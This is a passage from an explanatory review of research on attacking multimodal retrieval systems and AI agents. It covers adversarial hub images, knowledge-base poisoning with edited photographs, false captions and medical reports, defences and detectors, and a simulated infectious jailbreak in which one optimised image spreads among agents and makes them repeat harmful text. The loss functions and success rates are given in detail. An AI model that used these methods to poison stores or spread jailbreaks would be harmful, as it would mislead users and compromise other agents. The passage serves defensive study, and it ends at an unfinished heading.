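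Image-to-image search was much harder to disrupt. Zhang and colleagues searched 200 bird photographs, one per species, using 5,724 other bird photographs as queries. With ImageBind, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, though it was in the top ten for 87.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the modality gap explains the difference. Image queries are in the same region of the embedding space as the correct answers, so a hub has to outscore closer matches than it does when the queries are captions. The dataset may also matter, since every photograph shows a bird and even the wrong answers resemble the query.

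When agents interact, they use a written plan to search their albums for an image, which makes them more vulnerable. Searching with the last image received would probably make an agent harder to infect through retrieval.

### Attacks on an encoder the attacker cannot see

The results so far assume full access to the encoder, but Zhang and colleagues also tested two black-box attacks. In the first, they built a hub against three encoders at once and tried it on a fourth. In the second, they submitted up to 100,000 trial images to the target encoder and kept the changes that raised the score. The table below includes OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, tested with two image encoder designs, a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet-50.

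| Target encoder | First place with full access | First place, built on the other three | First place, trial images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 84.4% | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |

Transfer worked for ImageBind and the ViT version of OpenCLIP because ImageBind kept the core of that version's image encoder. Each was among the three encoders used to attack the other, so the attacker was in effect already using the target encoder. Transfer almost completely failed for the other two encoders, so these results provide no evidence that a hub can work on encoders of every design.

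With trial images alone, the hub reached the top ten for a modest 15% to 23% of queries across the four encoders, and results varied widely between attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked an example image-search application from Pinecone, a company that sells a database for embeddings. The application used a proprietary variant of CLIP, and the researchers built their hub using the public ViT version. In image-to-image search over the bird photographs, the hub appeared among the five results for 31.7% of queries and ranked first for 7.5%, compared with 4.1% when they had full access to the public encoder. The hub may have had weaker competition in Pinecone's application, which ranked the correct bird first for only 25.4% of queries, compared with 59.5% for the public encoder. The test shows that a hub can work in commercial software that its builder can't inspect, although this application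 was a demonstration rather than a customer's system.

### Hubs for a single topic

An attacker may prefer an image that appears only in searches about one topic. To build one, Zhang and colleagues averaged only the captions on that topic. They defined topics either by a word the captions share or by dividing the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar embeddings.

Word-based hubs ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing the word and 0.2% of captions in general. Cluster-based hubs ranked first for 100% of the captions in the cluster and 8.6% of captions in general. The 100% score is partly a result of the test design, because captions in a cluster are close together by definition and the researchers tested each hub on captions they had used to build it. But cluster hubs built from other datasets also did well, ranking first for 91.1% of the matching MS COCO captions when built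 from video captions and 96.7% when built from descriptions of sounds. An attacker targeting a narrow topic therefore does not need to know how users phrase their queries.

A topic hub would spread between agents only if enough of their plans were on its topic. If the hub always ranked first for its topic and never for anything else, about one plan in ten would have to be on topic for it to reach the threshold with ten-image albums. Agents working on a shared project could easily meet this condition, but agents chatting about unrelated subjects might not.

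### Correcting for hubs

Engineers already had ways to reduce natural hubs. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) introduced the one that Zhang and colleagues tested, known as QB-Norm. It keeps a bank of typical queries and compares each stored item with them in advance. When a new query q arrives, and the top-ranked item is one that also ranks highly for queries in the bank, QB-Norm replaces each item's similarity score s with:

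$$\frac{\exp(\lambda\,s(q,x))}{\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{bank}}\exp(\lambda\,s(b,x))}$$

The constant λ controls the strength of the correction. An item that scores highly for every query has a large denominator, so it loses much of its advantage.

In the worked example, suppose the bank contains the four queries and λ is 20. The image exactly at the average scores 0.60 for all four, so its corrected score is one quarter. The correct image for "a dog on a beach" scores 0.40 for that query and zero or less for the rest. That query contributes almost all of the denominator, so the image's corrected score is above 0.99 and it now ranks first.

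QB-Norm was just as effective against Zhang and colleagues' general hubs, but it did little to topic hubs.

| Hub | Queries | First place without QB-Norm | First place with QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Word-based | Containing the word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Word-based | All | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Cluster-based | In the cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Cluster-based | All | 8.6% | 0.1% |

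QB-Norm fails to suppress topic hubs because a bank of typical queries contains few on any one topic. A topic hub scores poorly for nearly all the queries in the bank, which keeps its normalization denominator small. If it does not rank highly for any of them, QB-Norm may not correct it at all. But the correction does remove almost all of the cluster hub's appearances outside its topic, which is a real obstacle for an attacker who wants an image to spread through a mixed population of agents.

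The main objection to QB-Norm in a large store is the amount of computation, since the comparisons have to be repeated whenever someone adds an item. If the operator repeats them only occasionally, a new hub can be retrieved for many queries before the next update. With a faster variant that Zhang and colleagues tried, general hubs ranked first for only 3.3% of queries but still reached the top ten for 45.2%. For an album of ten images, repeating the full calculation after every addition would take very little computation.

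Choosing the bank is harder. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) found that correction works considerably less well when the bank comes from a different dataset than the real queries. Agents' plans change with their tasks, so a bank that suits them now may not suit them later. *NeighborRetr*, a method presented in 2025, needs no bank because it reduces hubs while the encoder is being trained. But it targets natural hubs, and an attacker with access to the new encoder could compute a new average and aim at that.

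Zhang and colleagues also tested defences that alter the image, using common transformations such as blurring, JPEG compression and small changes of perspective. These lowered accuracy on clean searches, measured as the rate of ranking the correct image first, by 14.1% on average. A hub built to withstand the transformations still ranked first for 24.6% of queries. Encoders could also be trained to resist small pixel changes, but Zhang and colleagues point out that most successes with such training come from small-scale image classifiers. Training an encoder to ignore small differences between images also conflicts with retrieval, which depends on detecting them.

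### Newer encoders

Companies search images of document pages with encoders built on more recent vision-language models. Two 2025 studies tested these encoders and appear to disagree about how vulnerable they are.

In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) built a page image meant to rank first among 1,000 stored pages for any query. With a large version of CLIP, it ranked first for 90% to 98% of the test queries. With the newer ColPali-v1.3 and GME-Qwen2-VL-2B, it never ranked first, and it reached the top five for at most 6% and 19% of queries, respectively. They connect this to the modality gap, which is distinct in their plots of CLIP's embeddings and minimal in those of the other two models.

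Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) had more success against ColPali in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*. They altered a single screenshot in a store of about 1.2 million and tested it on queries they had not used to build it. The altered screenshot reached the top ten for 26.4% of these queries with ColPali and 41.9% with DSE, another recent encoder.

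Differences in the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Shereen and colleagues limited colour changes to 8 out of 255 and required the same image to control the model's answer, which left less freedom to optimise for retrieval. Zhuang and colleagues worked on retrieval alone, and their direct method had no such limit and left noticeable marks. ColPali's resistance in the first study may therefore partly reflect the tighter constraints on the attack. The evidence that a smaller modality gap protects an encoder is also weak. Shereen and colleagues tested the general attack on only 20 queries per run, and their version of CLIP ranked the correct page first for only 21% of queries, compared with 67% for ColPali, so a hub could outrank the correct page more easily. ColPali also compares each part of a query with many separate embeddings of a page, which makes a single average a less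 obvious target.

Still, neither study reports a general hub that regularly ranks first with the newer encoders, which is the result that matters most for agents that retrieve one image at a time. Neither study tested a store as small as an agent's album, where a much weaker hub might be enough.

More accurate versions of CLIP are not necessarily safer. Deguchi and colleagues looked for a single text that would match as many images as possible. They averaged image embeddings, trained a model to turn the average back into words, then replaced words one at a time to raise the score. The method needs only an encoder's inputs and outputs, not its parameters. They added the text to the captions in MS COCO and searched with images. For a widely used CLIP model from OpenAI, the share of searches that ranked a correct caption first fell from 50.5% to 44.2%. For a later, more accurate model from Apple,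 it fell from 70.4% to 41.1%.

The hub texts are mostly gibberish, so a person would notice them more easily than they would notice an altered photograph. Adding copies of such a text made retrieval even worse. The Apple model still found nearly all of the correct captions in its first 1,000 results when the store held one copy, but only 24.2% of them when it held 1,000 copies. An agent that retrieves several memories at once would face a similar problem if copies of a spreading item built up in its store.

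Commercial embedding services are vulnerable to manipulated text too. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested eight embedding models, including some available only through online services, and found the weakness in every setting it covered. In a test on image-to-text search with OpenCLIP, adding a few chosen tokens to a planted text gave near-perfect recall.

### Finding hubs in a store

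Ranking first for so many queries also makes a hub detectable. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Cisco and Tel Aviv University that runs thousands of sample queries against a store and counts how often each item appears among the 20 closest results. The scanner flags items whose counts are far above the median and gives extra weight to those retrieved by queries on many unrelated subjects.

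The researchers planted ten general hubs among about 5,000 images. The scanner ranked nine of them among its ten most suspicious items and all ten among its top 20. The researchers also scanned a million web passages with no planted hubs. None scored above 10, while planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored between 13 and 17. An operator could therefore set a threshold with few false alarms.

Topic hubs were again difficult to detect. The researchers planted ten of them along with 15 harmless general hubs. A general scan limited to ten alerts found none of the topic hubs because the harmless ones filled the top of the list. A scan that used only queries on the right topic found all ten, but an operator would have to run such a scan for every topic an attacker might choose.

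These figures may be optimistic for altered images, because the researchers optimised the planted hubs directly as embeddings. Limited pixel changes to a real image usually don't move its embedding all the way to the target, so its count could be less extreme. Habler and colleagues also did not test attackers who know about the scanner and try to evade it.

The scanner suits a large shared store better than an agent's album. It looks for rare outliers, and its core test became less reliable as planted items took up more of the store, especially for text and code. One adversarial image in an album of ten is 10% of the album. Every image in that album would also be among the 20 closest results for every query, so the scanner would have to count how often each image ranks first instead. An operator who could scan many agents' albums together would have more data, but would need to scan early,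 while copies of the image were still rare.

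## Experiments on poisoned image-and-text knowledge bases

The hub experiments end when the retriever ranks the stored items. In a complete system, a model then reads the top results and answers a question, so an attacker who wants a particular answer must also get the model to rely on the planted item. Researchers study both stages by planting items in a store of images and text, asking the system questions, and checking the search results and the answers.

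### Being retrieved and changing the answer

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, set out two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition is that the planted item matches the question more closely than every genuine item in the store. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when the planted item is its only evidence. If the attack works only through retrieval, its overall success rate, called the end-to-end rate, is a product:

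$$P(\text{attacker's answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{attacker's answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, measured all three quantities. They planted edited photographs in a store of 30,000 images, which the system searched using model-written captions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the captions, the planted image ranked first for 79.8% of questions. When given the planted image directly with the question, the same model produced the attacker's answer 69.5% of the time. The expected end-to-end rate is therefore 0.798 × 0.695, or about 55%. The highest rate they measured for this model on this store was 55.87%. With captions from Llama 4 Scout, retrieval fell to 57.2%, which lowers the expected rate to about 40%, and the lowest measured rate was 40.71%.

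The retrieval rate and the attack success rate can be much further apart. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on WebQA, a set of questions that people can answer from web images. The system retrieved the planted item for 99.8% of questions, but the open model LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to only 23.0%. On MultimodalQA, another question set, the figures were 88.8% and 56.8%. The paper notes that LLaVA received two items per WebQA question, so a genuine item next to the planted one could help it recover. But before the attack, LLaVA had answered only 26.0% of the WebQA questions correctly, compared with 59.2% on MultimodalQA. The low success rate on WebQA may therefore partly reflect LLaVA's poor use of any evidence, genuine or planted, and a more capable model would not necessarily be safer.

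Shereen and colleagues separate the retrieval and answer stages by also forcing the retriever to return the planted page, to measure its effect on the answer even when it would not have ranked first. The WebQA attack would look almost perfect if they reported only the retrieval rate, and a defender could not tell from the end-to-end rate alone which stage had stopped it.

### What the attacker knows and alters

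Most of these attacks require the attacker to know the exact question in advance. In *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026), the attacker knows the question and changes only the text attached to the image. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the attacker has never seen a question and has only a sample of the knowledge base's contents.

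| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker alters | Planted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Exact question and its image | Caption, plus pixels in one version | 5 per question |
| Ha and colleagues, single question | Exact question | Image and caption, plus pixels in one version | 1 per question |
| Liang and colleagues | Exact question | Visible content of a photograph | 1 per question |
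| Edemacu and Shokri | Exact question | Caption or other metadata | 1 per question |
| Shereen and colleagues, targeted | One question or a group | Pixels of a page image | 1 |
| Ha and colleagues, global | All the test questions | Pixels and caption | 1 or 5 in total |
| Shereen and colleagues, universal | A sample of similar questions | Pixels of a page image | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | A sample of the store | Pixels and report text | 40, under 1% of the store |

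An attacker who knows only the topic would fall somewhere between these cases. Shereen and colleagues intend their attack on a group of questions to spread false information about a topic, but their attacker still has the questions. Tests that reword the questions after the attacker has built the item are more informative about an attacker who knows only the topic. The researchers present rewording as a defence, but it also measures how precisely the attacker has to guess the wording.

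### Altered pixels and false captions

One version of Liu and colleagues' attack needs no access to any part of the system. Each question in their experiment consists of text and an image. The attacker pairs the same image with a caption that repeats the question and adds a false description. The researchers planted five such pairs per question among 481,782 genuine ones. The retriever returned planted pairs every time, and the eight answering models gave the attacker's answer to 98% of questions on average. The share of correct answers fell from 94% to 2%.

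An image that contradicts its caption might not get past a human moderator, so the second version uses a generated image that fits the false caption. The attacker then changes each colour value by up to 32 out of 255 to bring the pair closer to the question. The retrieval rate was 97%, and the models gave the attacker's answer 90% of the time. Without the colour changes, false pairs were retrieved for only 1% of questions.

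The gap between the two rates is probably small largely because of the number of planted pairs. The system retrieved three results, so five planted pairs could fill all three places and leave the model no genuine evidence. The experiment also used only 50 questions per dataset and models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Liu and colleagues tested four defences against two versions of the attack, one that altered an image's pixels and one that reused the question's image. None dealt well with both. Rewording the question weakened the altered-pixel version but had little effect on the other. Removing duplicates mainly weakened the reused-image version. Purification, which processes an image to remove adversarial changes, worked against altered pixels but did little against reused images, and it took too much computation for a large store. Searching images and captions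 separately weakened attacks but also worsened results on ordinary questions. An attacker who knew which defence an operator had chosen could often switch to the other version.

Ha and colleagues planted one item per question. Without access to the system, they had one model write a false caption and another generate a matching image. On MultimodalQA, the retriever ranked this item first for 36.0% of questions, and LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to 22.4%. Adjusting the image's pixels against the retriever raised these rates to 88.8% and 56.8%.

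They also tried a reranker, a second model that checks the first five results for relevance and chooses which to keep. With Qwen-VL-Chat as the reranker, reading both image and caption, the pixel-altered item stayed in the results for 75.2% of questions, down from 88.8% without a reranker. But the share for the plain false item rose from 36.0% to 68.8%. The reranker judges only relevance, so a convincing false item about the right subject can pass.

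Items built for one question also transferred between encoders better than general hubs did. Ha and colleagues built these items against CLIP and found they still worked with OpenCLIP and SigLIP, another text-and-image encoder, where retrieval of genuine items and correct answers both fell by about half. Such items probably transfer better because they already show the right subject and depend less on pixel changes tuned to a particular encoder.

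As before, rewording the questions gave little protection. A check that used CLIP to compare each image with its caption detected none of the planted items. A detector that looked for unusual text or disturbed pixels found 3.2% to 10.4% of them, depending on the attack. The researchers had set both detectors to flag 5% of clean items by mistake, so for some attacks the second detector flagged planted items less often than clean ones.

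### Photographs with one detail changed

In the *Vis-Poison* attack, the picture itself contains the false information. The attacker starts with a genuine photograph that answers the question. One model plans a small edit, an image editor carries it out, and another model checks that the edited photograph supports the wrong answer. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, the edit would change only the foot.

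This works because a system often processes an image twice for different purposes. When a model writes the caption to be stored with the image, it describes the main subject and usually omits the toes, so the caption is harmless and still matches the question. Later, the answering model focuses on the altered foot because of the question. The attacker needs no access to the system and controls none of the text stored with the image.

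Liang and colleagues tested two ways of searching, one through captions and the other by comparing the question directly with image embeddings. The ranges below cover nine captioning models for the first method and three encoders for the second.

| Store and search method | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 30,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, captions | 81.1–92.8% | 65.1–85.2% | 57.2–79.8% |
| COCO, image embeddings | 88.7–94.6% | 74.6–88.6% | 66.8–84.1% |
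| Flickr30k, captions | 91.4–97.9% | 75.1–91.7% | 67.0–88.0% |
| Flickr30k, image embeddings | 91.0–96.9% | 79.0–91.2% | 70.9–87.7% |

With 30,000 images, the attack's end-to-end success rate ranged from 40.16% to 65.40% across six answering models. Each model's best result across both stores and both search methods was between about 55% and 65%. The models were recent, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, so the attack doesn't depend on the weaknesses of older ones.

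Retrieval may have been easier than in practice. The questions came from WebQA, while the stores held everyday photographs from two other collections, so a planted picture of a particular bird or building probably had few genuine pictures of the same subject to outrank. The success rates also leave out failed edits. The researchers made one attempt for each of 6,046 suitable questions and obtained 4,416 usable images, or about 73%, although an attacker could try again. The model that approved the edited images also judged whether the answers matched the attacker's, so lenient judgments could have inflated the success rate.

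The researchers also asked each question without a retrieved image, to see whether the model already knew the answer. When a model had answered correctly, the planted image still led it to the attacker's answer in 62.4% of cases on average, so knowing the answer gave only limited protection. The kind of edit made more difference. Once the model had the image, colour changes succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for layout changes.

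The safeguards blocked few of these images. TruFor, a tool for detecting forged photographs, flagged 3.89% of 180 sampled images. A text check, which looked for hostile instructions and compared the caption's claims with the web, blocked 22.78%. The captions usually left out the altered detail, so there was little for this check to detect. When the planted image ranked first, giving the model three images instead of one reduced the attacker's success rate from 70.6% to 63.1%.

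### Changing only the text beside an image

Many organisations control their pictures more tightly than the descriptions attached to them. Edemacu and Shokri consider a retriever that scores each stored image by combining its own match with the question and its caption's match:

$$s = a\cos(q,\text{image}) + (1-a)\cos(q,\text{caption})$$

Here q is the question and a sets the weight given to the image. The attacker cannot change the first term, so they work only on the second. A language model writes many captions that include the false claim. The attacker discards those that fit the image poorly and, of the rest, keeps the one closest to the question.

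The headline success rate of over 91% needs careful interpretation because it comes from MultimodalQA with SigLIP, which found the correct image for only 15.2% of questions even before the attack, so a planted caption had little competition. CLIP found the correct image for 96.5% of questions before the attack, and the system using it retrieved the planted caption for 40.4%. The reported success rate with CLIP was 40.1% for LLaVA and 50.0% for BLIP-2, an older model.

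Edemacu and Shokri count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer appears word for word in the planted caption, even if the model never received that caption. Their success rate is 50.0%, but only 40.4% of the captions were retrieved, so some of the matches must be coincidences and the figure cannot be an end-to-end success rate.

The fall in correct answers is better evidence of harm. On WebQA with CLIP, LLaVA's accuracy dropped from 38.3% to 7.9%. The system retrieved two items per question, and the reported rates imply that it retrieved both the planted caption and a genuine image for at least 42% of questions. Retrieving a genuine item alongside the planted one evidently protected against the attack less than Ha and colleagues' explanation of their own WebQA result would suggest.

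Rewording the questions hardly changed the results. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA, the attack's reported success rate fell from 50.0% to 48.5%, so an attacker who can guess what people will ask doesn't need their exact words. Comparing images with their captions also failed as a defense. The scores for false captions largely overlapped with those for genuine ones, which is expected because the attacker had already discarded the captions that such a check would catch.

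### Attacks on many questions at once

To affect questions they have not seen, attackers usually return to the idea of a hub, but they now need it to control the answer as well. Shereen and colleagues adjust the pixels of a page image to reduce a combined loss:

$$L = 2L_{\text{retrieval}} + L_{\text{answer}}$$

The first part of the loss falls as the page moves closer to the target questions, and the second falls as the model becomes more likely to give the attacker's answer. In the targeted version, the loss also penalises the page for matching other questions or changing their answers, which makes the attack harder to notice. Some of Shereen and colleagues' targeted attacks still succeeded without access to the models, but the systems resisted the universal attack.

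Ha and colleagues' global attack starts with random noise and moves it towards all the questions in a test set. In their WebQA tests with LLaVA, the version that displaced more genuine evidence caused fewer wrong answers. LLaVA answered 26.0% of questions correctly before the attack. Five planted images built with access to the retriever alone removed all genuine items from the results, but LLaVA still answered 13.4% correctly. A single image built with access to every component left genuine retrieval at 44.9% but reduced correct answers to 0.4%. They optimised the images on the same questions they used for testing, so neither result shows how well the attack works on new questions. The attack also transferred poorly to other encoders.

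#### Medical images with unknown questions

Yang and colleagues studied systems in which a doctor submits an image and the retriever looks for similar images with their reports. Chest X-rays resemble each other closely, so any query has many genuine close matches. The attacker plants 40 local hubs instead of one general one. To make them, the attacker divides a sample of the store into 40 clusters of similar images and averages the embeddings of typical images in each. For each cluster, the attacker alters one suitable image to move its embedding towards that average, changing no colour value by more than 16 out of 255.

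Each altered image comes with a rewritten report. Models often have enough medical knowledge to reject obvious errors, so the false reports stay within the normal uncertainty of diagnosis. They may make a finding seem more or less serious, replace one disease with a similar-looking one, or change how urgent the follow-up appears.

With CLIP on IU-XRay, a public collection of chest X-rays, a planted item ranked first for 32.56% of queries, and at least one ranked in the top five for 75.87%. There were 40 planted items, so each ranked first for about 0.8% of queries on average. In Zhang and colleagues' image-to-image test, a single hub ranked first for 5.5% of queries, though the store of bird photographs was much smaller.

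Across all tasks, performance fell by an average of 8.78%, much less than one might expect from the retrieval rates. Performance fell far more when a planted item reached the model, as in GPT-5's results. The scores are rescaled so that guessing gives 0% and perfect performance gives 100%. The clean-store column averages results from several retrievers, while the poisoned-store results used CLIP.

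| Task | No retrieval | Clean store | Poisoned store | Only cases where a planted item was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, IU-XRay | 88.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% | 87.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 61.3% | 73.2% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| Classifying tissue, CRC100k | 45.4% | 92.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% |

In the cases with a planted item, GPT-5 scored lower on all three tasks than it did overall with no retrieval. Yang and colleagues also removed each half of the attack in turn. Performance recovered when they used unaltered images, which the system retrieved less often. It also recovered when they kept the altered images but restored the genuine reports, so retrieving an altered image did little harm if its report was accurate.

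With each of seven filters in place, the planted items still ranked first for between 25.2% and 33.3% of queries, compared with 32.6% without a defence. Discarding results with unusually high scores reduced this rate the most. Checking that images matched their reports was more effective for the top five results, reducing the share of queries with a planted item among them from 75.9% to 57.9%. This attack is inherently difficult for outlier filters to detect because the altered images sit near the centres of clusters and look typical.

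People found the false reports hard to spot too. Two doctoral students in medicine searched 200 texts for poisoned ones. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect search, was 0.09 when two texts were poisoned and 0.49 when 20 were. The exact figures are unreliable because the test had so few readers and poisoned texts.

### What these attacks lack for propagation

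In all six studies, the experiment ends when the model answers. The researchers score the answer, and the system neither saves it in the knowledge base nor sends it to another agent. The results therefore cover how a poisoned item is retrieved from one knowledge base and how it affects one model.

Saving the answers would not automatically make the poisoned items spread. If the edited rooster photograph led an agent to state the wrong number of toes, and the agent saved that statement in memory, the false claim could mislead it again or mislead another agent that read it. The photograph itself would still exist only where the attacker put it.

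In Gu and colleagues' exchange, the retrieval rate would determine β, and the generation rate would determine how many carriers become infected. Where agents write their own messages, the generation rates in these studies cannot be used as the chance of copying, because attacks are counted as successful when they produce a wrong answer or a refusal, neither of which contains a copy of the planted item.

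An item built for one question depends on shared tasks even more than a topic hub does. In *Vis-Poison*, retrieval improved as the store shrank, so an edited photograph in an album of ten would probably rank first very reliably whenever an agent asked the question it was built for. But few agents would ask that question outside a team working through the same set.

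## Simulations of an adversarial image spreading among agents

*Agent Smith* simulates an adversarial image that has to spread from one agent's album to the next, so the attack must work again after every copy. Gu and colleagues ran the simulations on open models from 2023 and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. *Cowpox* (2025), a study of defences, describes the attack as the first infectious jailbreak of systems built on vision-language models.

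### Three conditions for the image

An ideal image, in Gu and colleagues' account, would satisfy three conditions for any pair of agents.

1. Whatever plan the questioning agent writes, its retriever selects the adversarial image from the album.
2. Whatever the questioning agent's chat history contains, its model responds to the image with the attacker's target question.
3. Whatever the answering agent's chat history contains, its model responds to the image and the target question with the attacker's target answer.

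With such an image, the transmission probability β would be 1, and so would α, the chance that a carrier produces the attacker's output.

Only the retrieval condition directly affects β, since forwarding and storage are automatic. The other two conditions determine whether carriers become infected.

According to *Cowpox*, the harmful output also helps the image spread. This could happen indirectly, because the output enters both agents' chat histories and each agent writes its next plan from its history. But in Gu and colleagues' failed runs, β stayed high while few agents produced the target text, so the image can evidently spread without this effect.

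### Building one image from 512 chats

Gu and colleagues optimized the image on a sample of exchanges, because nobody can test an image against every possible plan and chat history. They ran 64 clean agents for 32 rounds, which produced 1,024 exchanges, and used 512 of them. From each exchange they took the plan and the two prompts that had led to the question and the answer. They adjusted the image's pixels to reduce three losses, one for each condition.

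The first loss covers retrieval. If p_m is the embedding of plan m, E(V) the embedding of the image, and M the number of exchanges:

$$L_R=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\bigl(p_m,\,E(V)\bigr)$$

This loss is the negative average cosine similarity between the image and the plans. Zhang and colleagues later created hubs by maximising the same average for captions, so Gu and colleagues' image is a hub for agents' plans.

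The other two losses measure how unlikely the model considers the target text. The text has K tokens, which are words or parts of words, and y_k is the k-th of them:

$$L_Q=-\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P\bigl(y_k\mid y_{<k},\,h^{Q}_m,\,V\bigr)$$

$$L_A=-\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P\bigl(y_k\mid y_{<k},\,h^{A}_m,\,q_m,\,V\bigr)$$

Here h_m is the agent's prompt, including its recent chat history, and q_m is the question in the recorded exchange. Both losses fall as the model becomes more confident about each successive token. For simplicity, Gu and colleagues used the same target text for the question and the answer. They gave retrieval twice the weight of either output:

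$$L = L_R + \tfrac{1}{2}L_Q + \tfrac{1}{2}L_A$$

The answer loss doesn't quite match the third condition, because the recorded exchanges contain ordinary questions, while an infected questioner sends the target text. The image still worked when agents received the target text as a question.

All three losses depend on the same limited pixel changes, so reducing one can make it harder to reduce the others. Changing the weight on retrieval had little effect on infection unless the weight became too large. A more serious problem is that, as with any hub, an image with high average similarity may not rank first for every plan. Gu and colleagues therefore tested versions of the image on exchanges they had not used to build it. Among the versions that reliably produced the target text, they chose the one with the highest similarity to its worst-matching plan.

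This check mattered because longer optimisation could produce a worse image. In one comparison, a version saved after 50 passes through the data led to 73% current infection at round 16, while a version saved after 100 passes led to 54%.

### Spread among 256 agents

The main tests used 256 agents running LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with CLIP as the retriever. Gu and colleagues gave the agents characters from the video game Animal Crossing, with hobbies and catchphrases, and filled their albums with pictures of game items such as toasters and garden benches. The attacker had not used these characters or albums to make the adversarial image. The tests began with the image in one agent's album.

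The target texts came from a public list of 574 harmful sentences. Gu and colleagues first removed the few that LLaVA-1.5 responded to badly without an attack. They counted an agent as infected only if its output matched the target exactly.

The simulations used two levels of chat diversity. The low-diversity prompts led to short, similar exchanges. The high-diversity prompts told agents to stay in character and explain their choice of picture, which produced longer and more varied text. Each figure below is a mean over five target texts, and colour changes are out of 255.

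| Change to the image | Chat diversity | Current infection, round 8 | Current infection, round 16 | Current infection, round 24 | Cumulative infection, round 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border of 6 pixels | Low | 14.1% | 90.6% | 99.1% | 93.8% |
| Border of 6 pixels | High | 9.5% | 81.5% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| Border of 8 pixels | Low | 14.1% | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| Border of 8 pixels | High | 12.0% | 86.6% | 98.4% | 92.0% |
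| Colours, up to 8 | Low | 14.1% | 90.4% | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Colours, up to 8 | High | 10.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 89.3% |
| Colours, up to 16 | Low | 14.1% | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| Colours, up to 16 | High | 10.5% | 82.4% | 98.8% | 88.2% |

Higher diversity delayed the outbreak by a round or two but didn't stop it. Even the six-pixel border, which covers about 7% of the picture, was enough to cause an outbreak.

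Current infection lags behind cumulative infection partly because a carrier usually behaves normally when it answers a clean partner. In that round, it processes the partner's image instead of its own.

The low-diversity results are suspiciously uniform across all four kinds of change. In each case, cumulative infection was 23.05% at round 8, 93.75% at round 16 and 99.61% at round 24. These figures are means of five runs, yet they correspond to exactly 59, 240 and 255 agents. Most likely, every run used the same sequence of random pairings and retrieval almost never failed. If so, the runs show how fast the image spreads when retrieval is reliable, but not how much an outbreak can vary with the pairings.

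#### Written instructions and one-by-one attacks

Gu and colleagues compared their image with two simpler attacks, neither of which infected any agents. One was a picture containing written instructions to select it and repeat the target text. The other was a planted chat record written to persuade agents to do the same.

These failures may be due more to LLaVA-1.5 than to written instructions. Gu and colleagues based the picture on cases where GPT-4V, a stronger model, had obeyed commands written in images, but they tested the picture only on LLaVA-1.5. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a text attack reached 60–80% of simulated assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, in chains of up to eight hops, without automatic forwarding.

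The researchers also considered an attacker who compromises one new agent per round. This attacker reaches at most 32 of the 256 agents after 32 rounds.

### Albums, chat histories and damaged images

Very short albums slowed the outbreak because an infected agent lost the adversarial image after receiving only a few other images. The table gives current infection at round 16 with high chat diversity.

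| Images in each album | Border of 6 pixels | Border of 8 pixels | Colours, up to 8 | Colours, up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.8% | 56.1% | 44.1% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 77.7% | 72.0% | 79.3% |
| 6 | 88.3% | 90.2% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| 8 | 86.3% | 88.9% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 88.9% | 85.5% | 89.7% |

Gu and colleagues attribute the slight decline at ten images to competition from the extra clean pictures. The evidence for this is weak, because only the six-pixel border shows a clear drop and results varied between experiments with the same settings. For colour changes of up to 16, current infection at round 16 was 82.4% in the main experiment and 89.7% in this one. Such variation is far too small to explain the slowdown with two images.

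Longer chat histories made little difference to infection. The researchers built the image using histories of three exchanges, then tested it on agents that remembered up to 15. Current infection at round 16 stayed between 78% and 91%, tending to rise with longer histories for the six-pixel border and fall for the colour changes. The number of recorded chats used to build the image mattered more. Infection generally rose with more chats, though the attack could still succeed with fewer than 512.

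The simulations also included the damage that images can suffer when software stores or sends them. The program randomly resized images, flipped them horizontally and applied JPEG compression. Current infection still reached about 90%, then fluctuated. But the attacker knew about these changes and had built the image to withstand them. The attacker could also alter the picture more than in the main tests, with a border of 16 pixels or colour changes of up to 32. An image built without this preparation might spread much less.

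### Mixed models and function calls

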